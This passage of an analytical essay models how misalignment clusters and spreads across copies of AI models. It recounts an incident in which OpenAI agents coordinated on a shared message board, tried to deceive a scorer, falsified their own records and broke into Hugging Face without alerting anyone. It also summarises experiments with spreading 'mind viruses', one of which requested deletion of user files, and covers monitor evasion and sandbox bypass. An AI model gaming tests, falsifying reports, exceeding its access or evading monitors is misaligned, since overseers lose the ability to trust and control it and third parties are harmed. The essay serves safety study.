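Two instances with the same weights and the same context are equally likely to misbehave, so a context that makes one misbehave will often do the same to the other. But if a million instances with the same weights work on unrelated tasks, they will run into a shared weakness at unrelated times.

A shared prompt, codebase or web page removes that protection because it exposes many instances to the same context at once. For example, if a company added the sentence from the labelling experiment to its standing instructions, its instances would all start mislabelling transcripts together.

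Misalignment can also spread between instances. An instance that reads a misaligned instance's output may become misaligned too, and write something that affects a third. Unlike a shared context, this spread increases the number of failures as well as clustering them.

### How large a cluster grows

The usual way to model such spread is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Write R for the number of other instances that each misaligned instance turns, on average. One misaligned instance turns R others, those turn R² more, and so on, so the average size of a cluster is

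1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

A cluster has two members on average when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the calculated average has no limit, though some clusters will still die out by chance. If R is 1.5 and the number of others each instance turns follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of clusters die out and the rest grow until they run out of instances to turn.

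In the hypothetical deployment with a p of one in a million, ten instances a day become misaligned on their own. Spread with an R of 0.5 raises the total to 20, and an R of 0.9 raises it to 100. Increasing R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 200.

R is the number of instances that a misaligned instance reaches, multiplied by the chance that it makes each one misaligned. A company can therefore raise R without changing the model, for example by letting each agent message ten other agents instead of two.

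### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of copies failing together is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

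The behaviour began two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI traces it to training runs in May, when some agents could not complete tasks because a file was missing or out of reach. One agent left a note in Artifactory, a software package store that many agents shared, asking others to upload the file it needed. Other agents found such notes, and they came to use the store as a message board. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on duty advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the store, which wiped the messages, but the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

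OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to get a secret text, or flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

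ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the new package store. Late on July 8, one of them posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

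The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for the intended method, so they did not simply submit the flags. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, learn how the scorer worked, and falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained a falsified command or result, all in small tests.

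The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped the platform held data that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract files from one of the company's servers, and another posted instructions for repeating this. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. About 700 took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

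The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the others on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

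### How far the agents followed one another

The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One agent overrode its own objection, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People have often quoted this line when discussing the incident publicly, but other motives were more common. METR had language models sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive, allowing several motives per agent.

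| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These counts are rough because METR had no time to check them carefully. They suggest that most agents joined because they already had the same aim and the board offered a way to pursue it, while fewer joined because others asked or needed help. The agents' written reasoning may leave out some of their peers' influence.

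Other evidence shows that the group did change what its members were willing to do. Agents nearing the end of their budgets volunteered, sometimes under pressure, for experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One hesitated to give up its remaining chances, then reasoned that it should keep its promise because the result would help many others. A single agent handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

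Some of the similarity arose without any contact between agents. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the same day or the next. The internal research model was also trained while the earlier board existed, which may have built a habit of looking for other agents into its weights. OpenAI wiped the store on July 6, which deleted the messages but could not have removed any such habit from the weights, and agents had a new board within three days.

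The copies also failed to check one another. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. If 1,300 agents each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, there would be about 13 reports on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 500,000. But copies of a model are not independent, and if they all share a reluctance to report, adding more of them does little to make a report likely.

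The investigation was also vulnerable to shared weaknesses. METR had six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

### Grok on X

A chatbot that posts in public can influence its own later replies, since other instances may read the posts and people's reactions to them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period in 2025. The article treats this as a stray character trait that spread through the internet during deployment.

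The case shows that a public chatbot can adopt an offensive persona in many conversations within a short time. It is weaker evidence that the persona spread from one instance to another, because the instances also shared weights and standing instructions, and a change to the instructions could have caused the same pattern. If the instructions were the cause, correcting them would end the failure, but if Grok was copying its own posts, the old posts could bring the persona back until someone removed them.

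### Experiments on spread between agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly tested the spread of mind viruses, which they define as ideas or goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. To create one, they had a language model write many versions of a message, kept those that spread best, and rewrote them over several rounds.

In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent instructions that contained the virus and allowed it only to message the others. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the virus's idea. A virus about protecting whales spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. A virus promoting AI dominance over humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among copies of Claude Haiku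 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents abandoned their work, and some wrote programs to spread the message or planned to "purge" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

Spread was much weaker when the infected agent could contact only one other agent, which had to pass the idea on. The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost their contexts, so a virus could survive only in files an agent had kept. Each newly infected agent then met new ones, for up to ten steps. These viruses contained requests for an action, such as saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency or deleting files from the user's home directory.

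If p is now the chance that one meeting passes on the virus, R is p times the number of agents that each infected agent meets. The virus therefore tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p agents.

| Agent carrying the virus | Chance of infecting the next agent | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent, with no other instructions | 61% | More than 1.6 |
| A later agent that stored the virus in its standing instructions | 55% | More than 1.8 |
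| A later agent that stored it in another file | 17% | More than 5.9 |

About 88% of the later carriers stored the virus in their standing instructions, which an agent reads every time it starts. Those that stored it elsewhere usually did not pass it on. The infection rate stayed roughly constant along the chain, largely because the viruses included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Viruses that carried an opinion instead of an action often changed as they spread. One began as a demand for AI rights and became a custom of treating other agents kindly.

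The researchers measured these rates with viruses they had tuned on the two models they used most, in a setting where agents had little to do but talk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not always safer. Giving agents a task lowered the rate, mainly because infected agents worked on the task instead of spreading the message. Agents given a one-paragraph warning about mind viruses were almost totally immune. With p near zero, R stays below 1 however many agents meet.

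Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not evolve a successful virus there using messages alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempted viruses but no sign that any had spread widely. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

A trait might also spread between agents without any recognisable message. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a version based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents in the study held harmless discussions that contained specially chosen words, and these words shifted other agents' preferences among animals. Such preferences are harmless, but both agents could miss the change, so a warning paragraph or a filter for suspicious messages might not help.

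### Anderson's argument

Many accounts of catastrophic risk from AI concern coherent misalignment. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that context-dependent misalignment is also dangerous when it is correlated across copies of a model. One example is a model strongly driven to score highly on a task it cannot complete.

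1. When one instance becomes misaligned in a particular context, others are likely to follow, either because they influence one another or because they share an environment such as a company's code repository or a popular website.
2. Many instances may therefore turn at about the same time, without a common plan or a lasting goal.
3. Evidence that a model has no coherent goal across contexts is then not enough to show that it is safe.

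Anderson still considers correlated failures less risky than deliberate scheming by many instances, but thinks AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate them. Redwood Research goes further and argues that spread during deployment could produce lasting misalignment (see the next section).

Anderson's main evidence is the Hugging Face attack, and he points out two weaknesses in it. The agents could hardly have found the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion. Also, at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Although 90% of the agents that used the board joined the attack, agents doing ordinary work might have refused.

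In an invented example of the branching model, a misaligned instance reaches 20 others and turns 90% of those that are already cheating and none of the rest. If 5% of instances are cheating, R is 20 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.9, and clusters average ten members. If a message board lets each instance reach 40 others, R is 1.8 and clusters can grow until they include most of the cheating instances. But they can't include more than 5% of all instances unless contact with the group also turns instances that were behaving well. The public evidence does not settle whether this happens.

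The other weakness is that OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. UK AISI's runs, in which agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, also had filters switched off. Neither case shows how large a cluster would become in a commercial product.

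Large clusters should also be easier to detect than single failures. If a monitor has only a 1% chance of flagging each misaligned run, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one run in a cluster of 1,000 more than 99.99% of the time. That advantage disappears if the monitor misses every run for the same reason, so Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different developer. Monitoring also helps only if people act on the flags. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI received alerts on June 27 and July 5 but restarted the tests on July 7.

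Anderson also argues that groups of agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members had. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to shut them down. He calls the evidence from the attack mixed. The agents sought one another out when they were stuck and rebuilt their board after OpenAI wiped it, but they remained focused on passing a test.

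## Whether rare episodes can add up to a catastrophe

Thousands of misaligned episodes do not amount to a catastrophe if none of them causes lasting damage. Write s for the share of episodes that do serious and irreversible harm. A model that deletes a database with a good backup does no irreversible harm, and one that deletes a shopping list does no serious harm, so neither episode counts towards s. The expected number of episodes that do count is

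N × p × s.

If p is one in a million, the hypothetical deployment of 10 million runs a day produces 3,650 episodes a year. The next table shows how much the outcome then depends on s.

| s | Seriously harmful episodes expected in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The published evidence gives only an upper limit on s. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none of the highest severity. If every alert had been an independent misaligned episode, the rule of three would put the share of episodes at the highest level below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 11 a year in this example. The real limit is higher because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the model.

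### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system.

In a low-stakes situation, the developer doesn't have to foresee difficult cases, because it can train the model on the cases that arise. When the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. The model does little harm in the meantime because no single decision has serious consequences.

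Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Suppose an AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost if the AI behaves well afterwards, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain the AI on the results. The goal is that the total loss, compared with an aligned model, grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as the number of decisions T grows, falling to a tenth when T is 100 times larger. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this form for simpler learning problems, but Christiano gives only informal reasons for expecting something similar from neural networks.

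The guarantee is useful only if ρ × k, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical deployment retrains its model once a month, so that k is about 300 million runs. If no run can cost more than a dollar, ρ × k is at most about $300 million, which a large company could survive. If one run could cause an unrecoverable disaster, good average behaviour afterwards does not help. Christiano calls this other half of the problem "handling catastrophes", and others call it high-stakes alignment.

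Even if s were zero and the whole deployment seemed low-stakes, AI could still do great harm through individually trivial decisions, as Christiano warns. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, their situation may deteriorate in many small steps without anyone seeing a reason to retrain it. Retraining also doesn't always fix failures that developers do recognise. GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts a fifth more often than GPT-5.2, although OpenAI was tracking that behaviour.

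### Why a rare episode may do little harm

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April, makes the most detailed case that rare episodes are not very dangerous. It covers the model's use inside Anthropic, where the worry is that a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research, leaving security holes for future models, or copying its own weights to an outside computer.

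Anthropic thinks that misalignment is usually less dangerous when fewer inputs trigger it. One reason is that a model that misbehaves in only a few contexts is unlikely to be in one of them when it has a chance to do great damage. The rate of seriously harmful episodes per run is

Σ D(x) × q(x) × s(x),

where s(x) is the share of episodes in context x that do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in 10,000 offers an opportunity for serious harm and that a misaligned model always takes it. If misalignment strikes one run in a million regardless of opportunity, the two coincide about once in 1,000 days of the hypothetical deployment. If only the opportunities themselves trigger the misalignment, and the overall rate is the same, all ten of the day's episodes do serious harm.

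Anthropic accepts that triggers and opportunities may be correlated, since a situation that looks like a good chance to do something harmful may also make a model more inclined to do it. The security exercises that went wrong this summer, for example, gave models a reason to attack, the ability to do so and, by mistake or oversight, access to real systems, all in the same context.

Small actions can also add up if something connects them. A model that has the same goal in every run could take a minor step in one run that makes a larger step possible in a later one. Episodes that are triggered separately can add up only if an early episode influences what later instances read, or if the same trigger appears in many similar contexts.

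Narrow misalignment should also be easier to recognise when it appears. A model that is misaligned on most inputs would misbehave during training, where the developer penalises overt misbehaviour, so any that survives is likely to be careful and covert. A rare trigger may never have come up in training, in which case the model has not been taught to hide its response. A model that misbehaves only rarely can also help monitor other agents, though Anthropic adds that this works only if their failures are independent. Copies of a model may not meet that condition, since none of the agents METR examined in the attack on Hugging Face alerted a person.

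Rarity also makes misaligned behaviour harder to find before release. Anthropic has tested its auditing process four times on models it deliberately made misaligned. In the latest test, the model inserted flaws into code only after several sessions had used the same memory file. The audit missed the misalignment, although the three earlier audits had detected it in their models. Anthropic's monitoring of real use does detect the sabotage. The company also says its staff were not using models in a way that would trigger this behaviour, but a new tool or scaffold could change that.

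### Harm in small pieces, and repeated attempts

Christiano's worry about many small harms corresponds to one danger Anthropic examined, that a model might quietly do poor work on safety research. Each lapse would look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic argues that rare, minor underperformance could escape notice but would hardly matter, and that researchers who check the model's work closely would notice frequent, severe underperformance. For any project that is some employee's main priority, the company expects that deliberate underperformance would not lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions or more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly. It also expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

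Deliberate attacks are a different case, because one success may be enough. Anthropic argues that a model which tries such an attack at all will probably try more than once, which gives monitors several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes n good opportunities and an independent chance of attacking at each. A model is most likely to attack exactly once if that chance is 1/n, and the probability of exactly one attack is then

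(1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

which is about 37% when n is large. In the other 63% of cases, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

If the expected number of attacks is one, the chance of at least one attack is 63%, but the chance of two or more is only 26%. Among the cases with any attack, 58% have exactly one. That share rises to 95% if the expected number is 0.1 and falls to 16% if it is 3. Repeated attacks therefore help to expose fairly frequent behaviour, but for the rarest kinds the first attack will usually be the only one.

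Anthropic mostly monitors its internal agents after the fact, which it says makes the monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. For those, it relies on measures that block an action before it happens. The company thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the sandboxes or automatic blockers used for its most autonomous work, since the model had bypassed earlier versions of them to do harmless things.

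Anthropic also considers whether misalignment could spread from one instance to others. It argues that instances communicate mainly through text, in channels that employees read or automatic monitors scan. If a large piece of text that causes misalignment reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice. A first attempt to spread would also probably fail, or cause misbehaviour that is easy to detect. Anthropic accepts that agents could communicate over the open internet, where there is less monitoring, but considered that risk low because few customers had access to the model.

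This reasoning covers attacks that take days and damage that people can repair. The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can miss even a large group, but Anthropic's claim applies only to deployments with safeguards like its own, which that test lacked.

### How Anthropic's rating changed

Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk has changed over successive reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, and its section on sabotage includes models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the new rating from the August report and the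 company's reason for it.

| Assessment | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Anthropic |
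| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Axios |

The ratings are words rather than probabilities, so they show the direction of change better than its size. Anthropic was already more confident about some risks than others in February. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 calls the chance of coherent dangerous goals very low, but describes the case against context-dependent misalignment as "somewhat weaker" because it depends on which scenarios the tests include. Anthropic relies on its safeguards to handle the remaining risk.

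Axios reports that the summer's cybersecurity incidents were Anthropic's reason for the August change. The incidents are relevant to p, to s, and to how well tests before release can find a problem. The August rating came before Anthropic's September assessment, which reclassified the incidents as misalignment.

The August report breaks the risk into parts much like those of N × p × s. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains the report, describes three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the report multiplies three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to escape Anthropic's safeguards.

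| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in most contexts | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, in some contexts only | Low (one rating for likelihood and harm together) | | Low |

The argument from rare failures is mainly about the last row. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic gives a low rating there partly because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough. For harm that people can reverse, Anthropic expects the safeguards to work because a model that attacks will do so several times, many of these attempts will happen where a monitor can see them, the monitor will catch at least one, and staff will then repair the damage. If each of these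 four claims had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, an invented figure, all four would hold 66% of the time.

Nearly all of these judgements also depend on models being bad at covert action, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. The guide describes many of the arguments as vague, and notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's July incident. The "low" rating therefore applies to models with limited stealth and is based on only part of the summer's evidence.

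### How a rare goal could become common

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks companies should worry more about a model that acquires a goal after release than about one that leaves training with a hidden goal.

1. A model whose motives are mostly good may adopt a misaligned goal in rare contexts, such as an unusually ambitious task in the real world.
2. Tests before release may never produce those contexts, so the developer sees nothing wrong.
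3. Ambitious long-term goals tend to spread, because an instance that has one benefits if other instances work towards it too.
4. Instances can influence one another, for example through shared code, the internet or stored memories, or by gaining control over the systems that run other instances.

If all four hold, context-dependent misalignment can turn into consistent misalignment during deployment. Mallen points out that this route demands less of a model than deceiving its developer throughout training, because a model that isn't yet misaligned during its tests has no misalignment to hide.

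The risk can grow while p stays the same. Suppose, in an invented example, that an ambitious goal appears in one run in a billion, or between three and four times a year in the hypothetical deployment. If each appearance has a 1% chance of establishing itself among other instances, the chance that this happens within a year is about 4%. If models become better at persuading or controlling other instances and the chance per appearance rises to 20%, the yearly chance is 52%.

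Mallen considers the whole sequence "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable, too easy to notice and too poor at long-term planning. He expects this to change as models improve and companies give them more lasting memory and access. OpenAI's agents recruited each other for the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence for the fourth premise. But they were trying to pass a test, so the attack is better evidence that goals can spread than that ambitious goals spread especially well.

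Mallen also criticises the companies' published assessments. When he wrote, only Anthropic's April update had discussed the spread of misalignment during a particular model's deployment. The safety documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not, although he thought Meta's was better than the others at combining its evidence into an overall judgement.

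Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis but objects that the later parts of the update, including its overall assessments, ignore it. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does rely on the analysis when it argues that instances would find it difficult to coordinate targeted sabotage of safety research. Its overall assessments do leave the subject out. Mallen wants Anthropic to treat spread as a danger in its own right and to consider whether a model's motives stay stable during deployment. The August report covers eight routes to catastrophe, two more than the April update, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, but spread between instances is not one of them.

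The main disagreement is about what happens to early attempts. Anthropic expects the first ones to fail visibly, which would give it time to respond. Redwood Research argues in its article that a misaligned instance without a good opportunity might not try at all, so attempts may cluster at the moments when they are likely to succeed. Even if Anthropic caught the early ones, later ones might still work. Mallen adds, as an exception that favours Anthropic's view, that an instance whose goal concerns only its current task cannot wait for a better moment, so it may take more risks.

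### Whether heavy use exposes failures in time to fix them

A rare failure will show up sooner in a popular model than in a little-used one, and the developer can then fix it. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are of a few kinds or many.

Suppose there are 10,000 distinct types of failure, each with a rate of one in 10 billion. At 10 million runs a day, they cause 10 episodes a day in total, but any one type appears only once in 1,000 days on average. Now suppose the developer notices every episode and immediately removes the type of failure behind it. If type i causes λᵢ episodes a day, the chance that it has not yet appeared after t days is e^(−λᵢt), so the expected number of episodes on day t is

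Σ λᵢ × e^(−λᵢt).

After a year, 69% of the failure types (e^(−0.365)) have not appeared. The developer has made about 3,060 perfect repairs, which have cut the rate from 10 episodes a day to 6.9. The next table compares this deployment with two that start at the same rate but have fewer failure types.

| Types of failure | Rate of each type | Episodes a day at the start | After 30 days | After a year |
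|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 9.7 | 6.9 |

With 10 types of failure, the developer solves the problem within days. With 10,000, halving the rate would take almost two years, and developers often replace their models within months. The repairs then last only if they carry over to the next model and that model has no new types of failure.

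More volume speeds up repairs but doesn't reduce the harm. At 100 million runs a day, about 9,740 of the 10,000 types would appear in the first year. If the developer fixes each type at first sight, the deployment causes one episode per type, or 10,000 in total, regardless of daily volume. If each type has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreversible harm when it first appears, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Fixing types after they appear is therefore a good safeguard in low-stakes settings, where the first occurrence is tolerable, but a poor one in high-stakes settings.

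The calculation also assumes that the developer detects every episode. If the developer recognises only one in ten, it takes ten occurrences on average to find each type of episode, and a year of repairs lowers the rate by less than 4%.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general version of this argument in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. He imagines a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million that faces claims of about $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade, and so on without limit. He assumes large claims are common enough to make the average infinite. The insurer finds ways to prevent the fires it has seen, and after some decades it has eliminated 95% of them. The average is still infinite because it comes from the largest fires, which have different causes. Wentworth adds that the insurer is worse off in one respect, because it no longer sees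 the moderately bad fires that would have served as warnings.

The same thing would happen to a developer whose model combined the top and bottom rows of the table. Episodes would fall from 20 a day to about 10 within weeks and then hardly change. Anyone who measured the trend in the first month would think it was excellent.

Readers of Wentworth's post correctly object that no insurer can lose more than its policies cover, so its average loss is finite. But the size of the largest possible loss can still largely determine the average. If the probability density of a loss of size x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), as in Wentworth's example, raising the largest possible loss a hundredfold makes the average about ten times as large. For an AI agent, the largest possible loss depends on what the agent can access, so restricting its access reduces the average harm even if it fails just as often.

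Another objection is that real failures may be less varied. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, where problems arise from interactions between six of them, giving a trillion (100^6) possible combinations. A commenter replies that these possible failures need not be likely, and that actual failures tend to be simpler. If each repair in the earlier example also removed nine related types, the 10,000 types would behave like 1,000, and a year of repairs would cut the rate by 97% instead of 30%.

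There is little evidence on how far repairs carry over to other situations, and it is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's training against unauthorised actions seems to have carried over to OpenAI's test with an off-limits target, but apparently not to AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks.

Commenters also question whether rare mistakes could cause the worst outcomes. One argues that an existential catastrophe is so hard to cause by accident that an AI could do it only by trying, and that an AI able to succeed would handle new situations well enough to avoid most mistakes. Wentworth replies that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its motives do. The summer's incidents fit that reply on a smaller scale. The models were skilled enough to break into systems they had never seen, but they misjudged whether they should.

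A failure can do lasting damage even if it is fixed quickly. The discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* includes the case of Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In August 2012, a software error sent many unintended orders to the stock market. Staff stopped it after about 45 minutes, but the firm had lost too much money to remain independent.

### Which remedies change which factor

Expected harm depends on N, p and s. Correlation affects how many episodes happen together, and repair time affects how long each type of failure continues. Most safety measures act mainly on one of these five factors.

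| Remedy | What it mainly lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting who can use a model, or releasing it gradually | N | The remaining use may be more sensitive |
| Better training, clearer instructions, fixing impossible tasks | p | The improvement may not reach contexts that the developer did not foresee |
| Limiting permissions, requiring approval for irreversible actions, blocking dangerous commands | s | Agents become less useful, and a capable model may find a way round |
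| Isolating instances, using a different model as the monitor | Correlation | Agents that cannot cooperate also do less useful work |
| Monitoring after the fact, reporting incidents, withdrawing a faulty model quickly | Time to repair | It comes too late for irreversible harm |

The expected number of seriously harmful episodes is the product of N, p and s, so cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the expected number tenfold. Reducing s has the advantage that the developer doesn't need to know in advance what will trigger the misbehaviour. For example, an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them in any context, foreseen or not, unless it gets round the restriction.

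Some measures change more than one factor. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to model weights. Because weights are very large files, the speed limit makes stealing them slow. This gives monitors more time to detect a theft and lowers s, since staff may stop it before it is complete.

Slow repair can undo much of the benefit of detection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons. That filter guards against misuse, but the same delay would matter for misaligned behaviour. In the top row of the repair table, 10 types of failure cause 10 episodes if the developer fixes each one immediately. If every fix took eleven months, they would cause more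 than 3,000.

Better training can also raise N and s, because people trust a better model with more. Anthropic expects that a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview would probably receive a higher risk rating. The company concludes that keeping risks low requires safety measures to improve faster as models improve.
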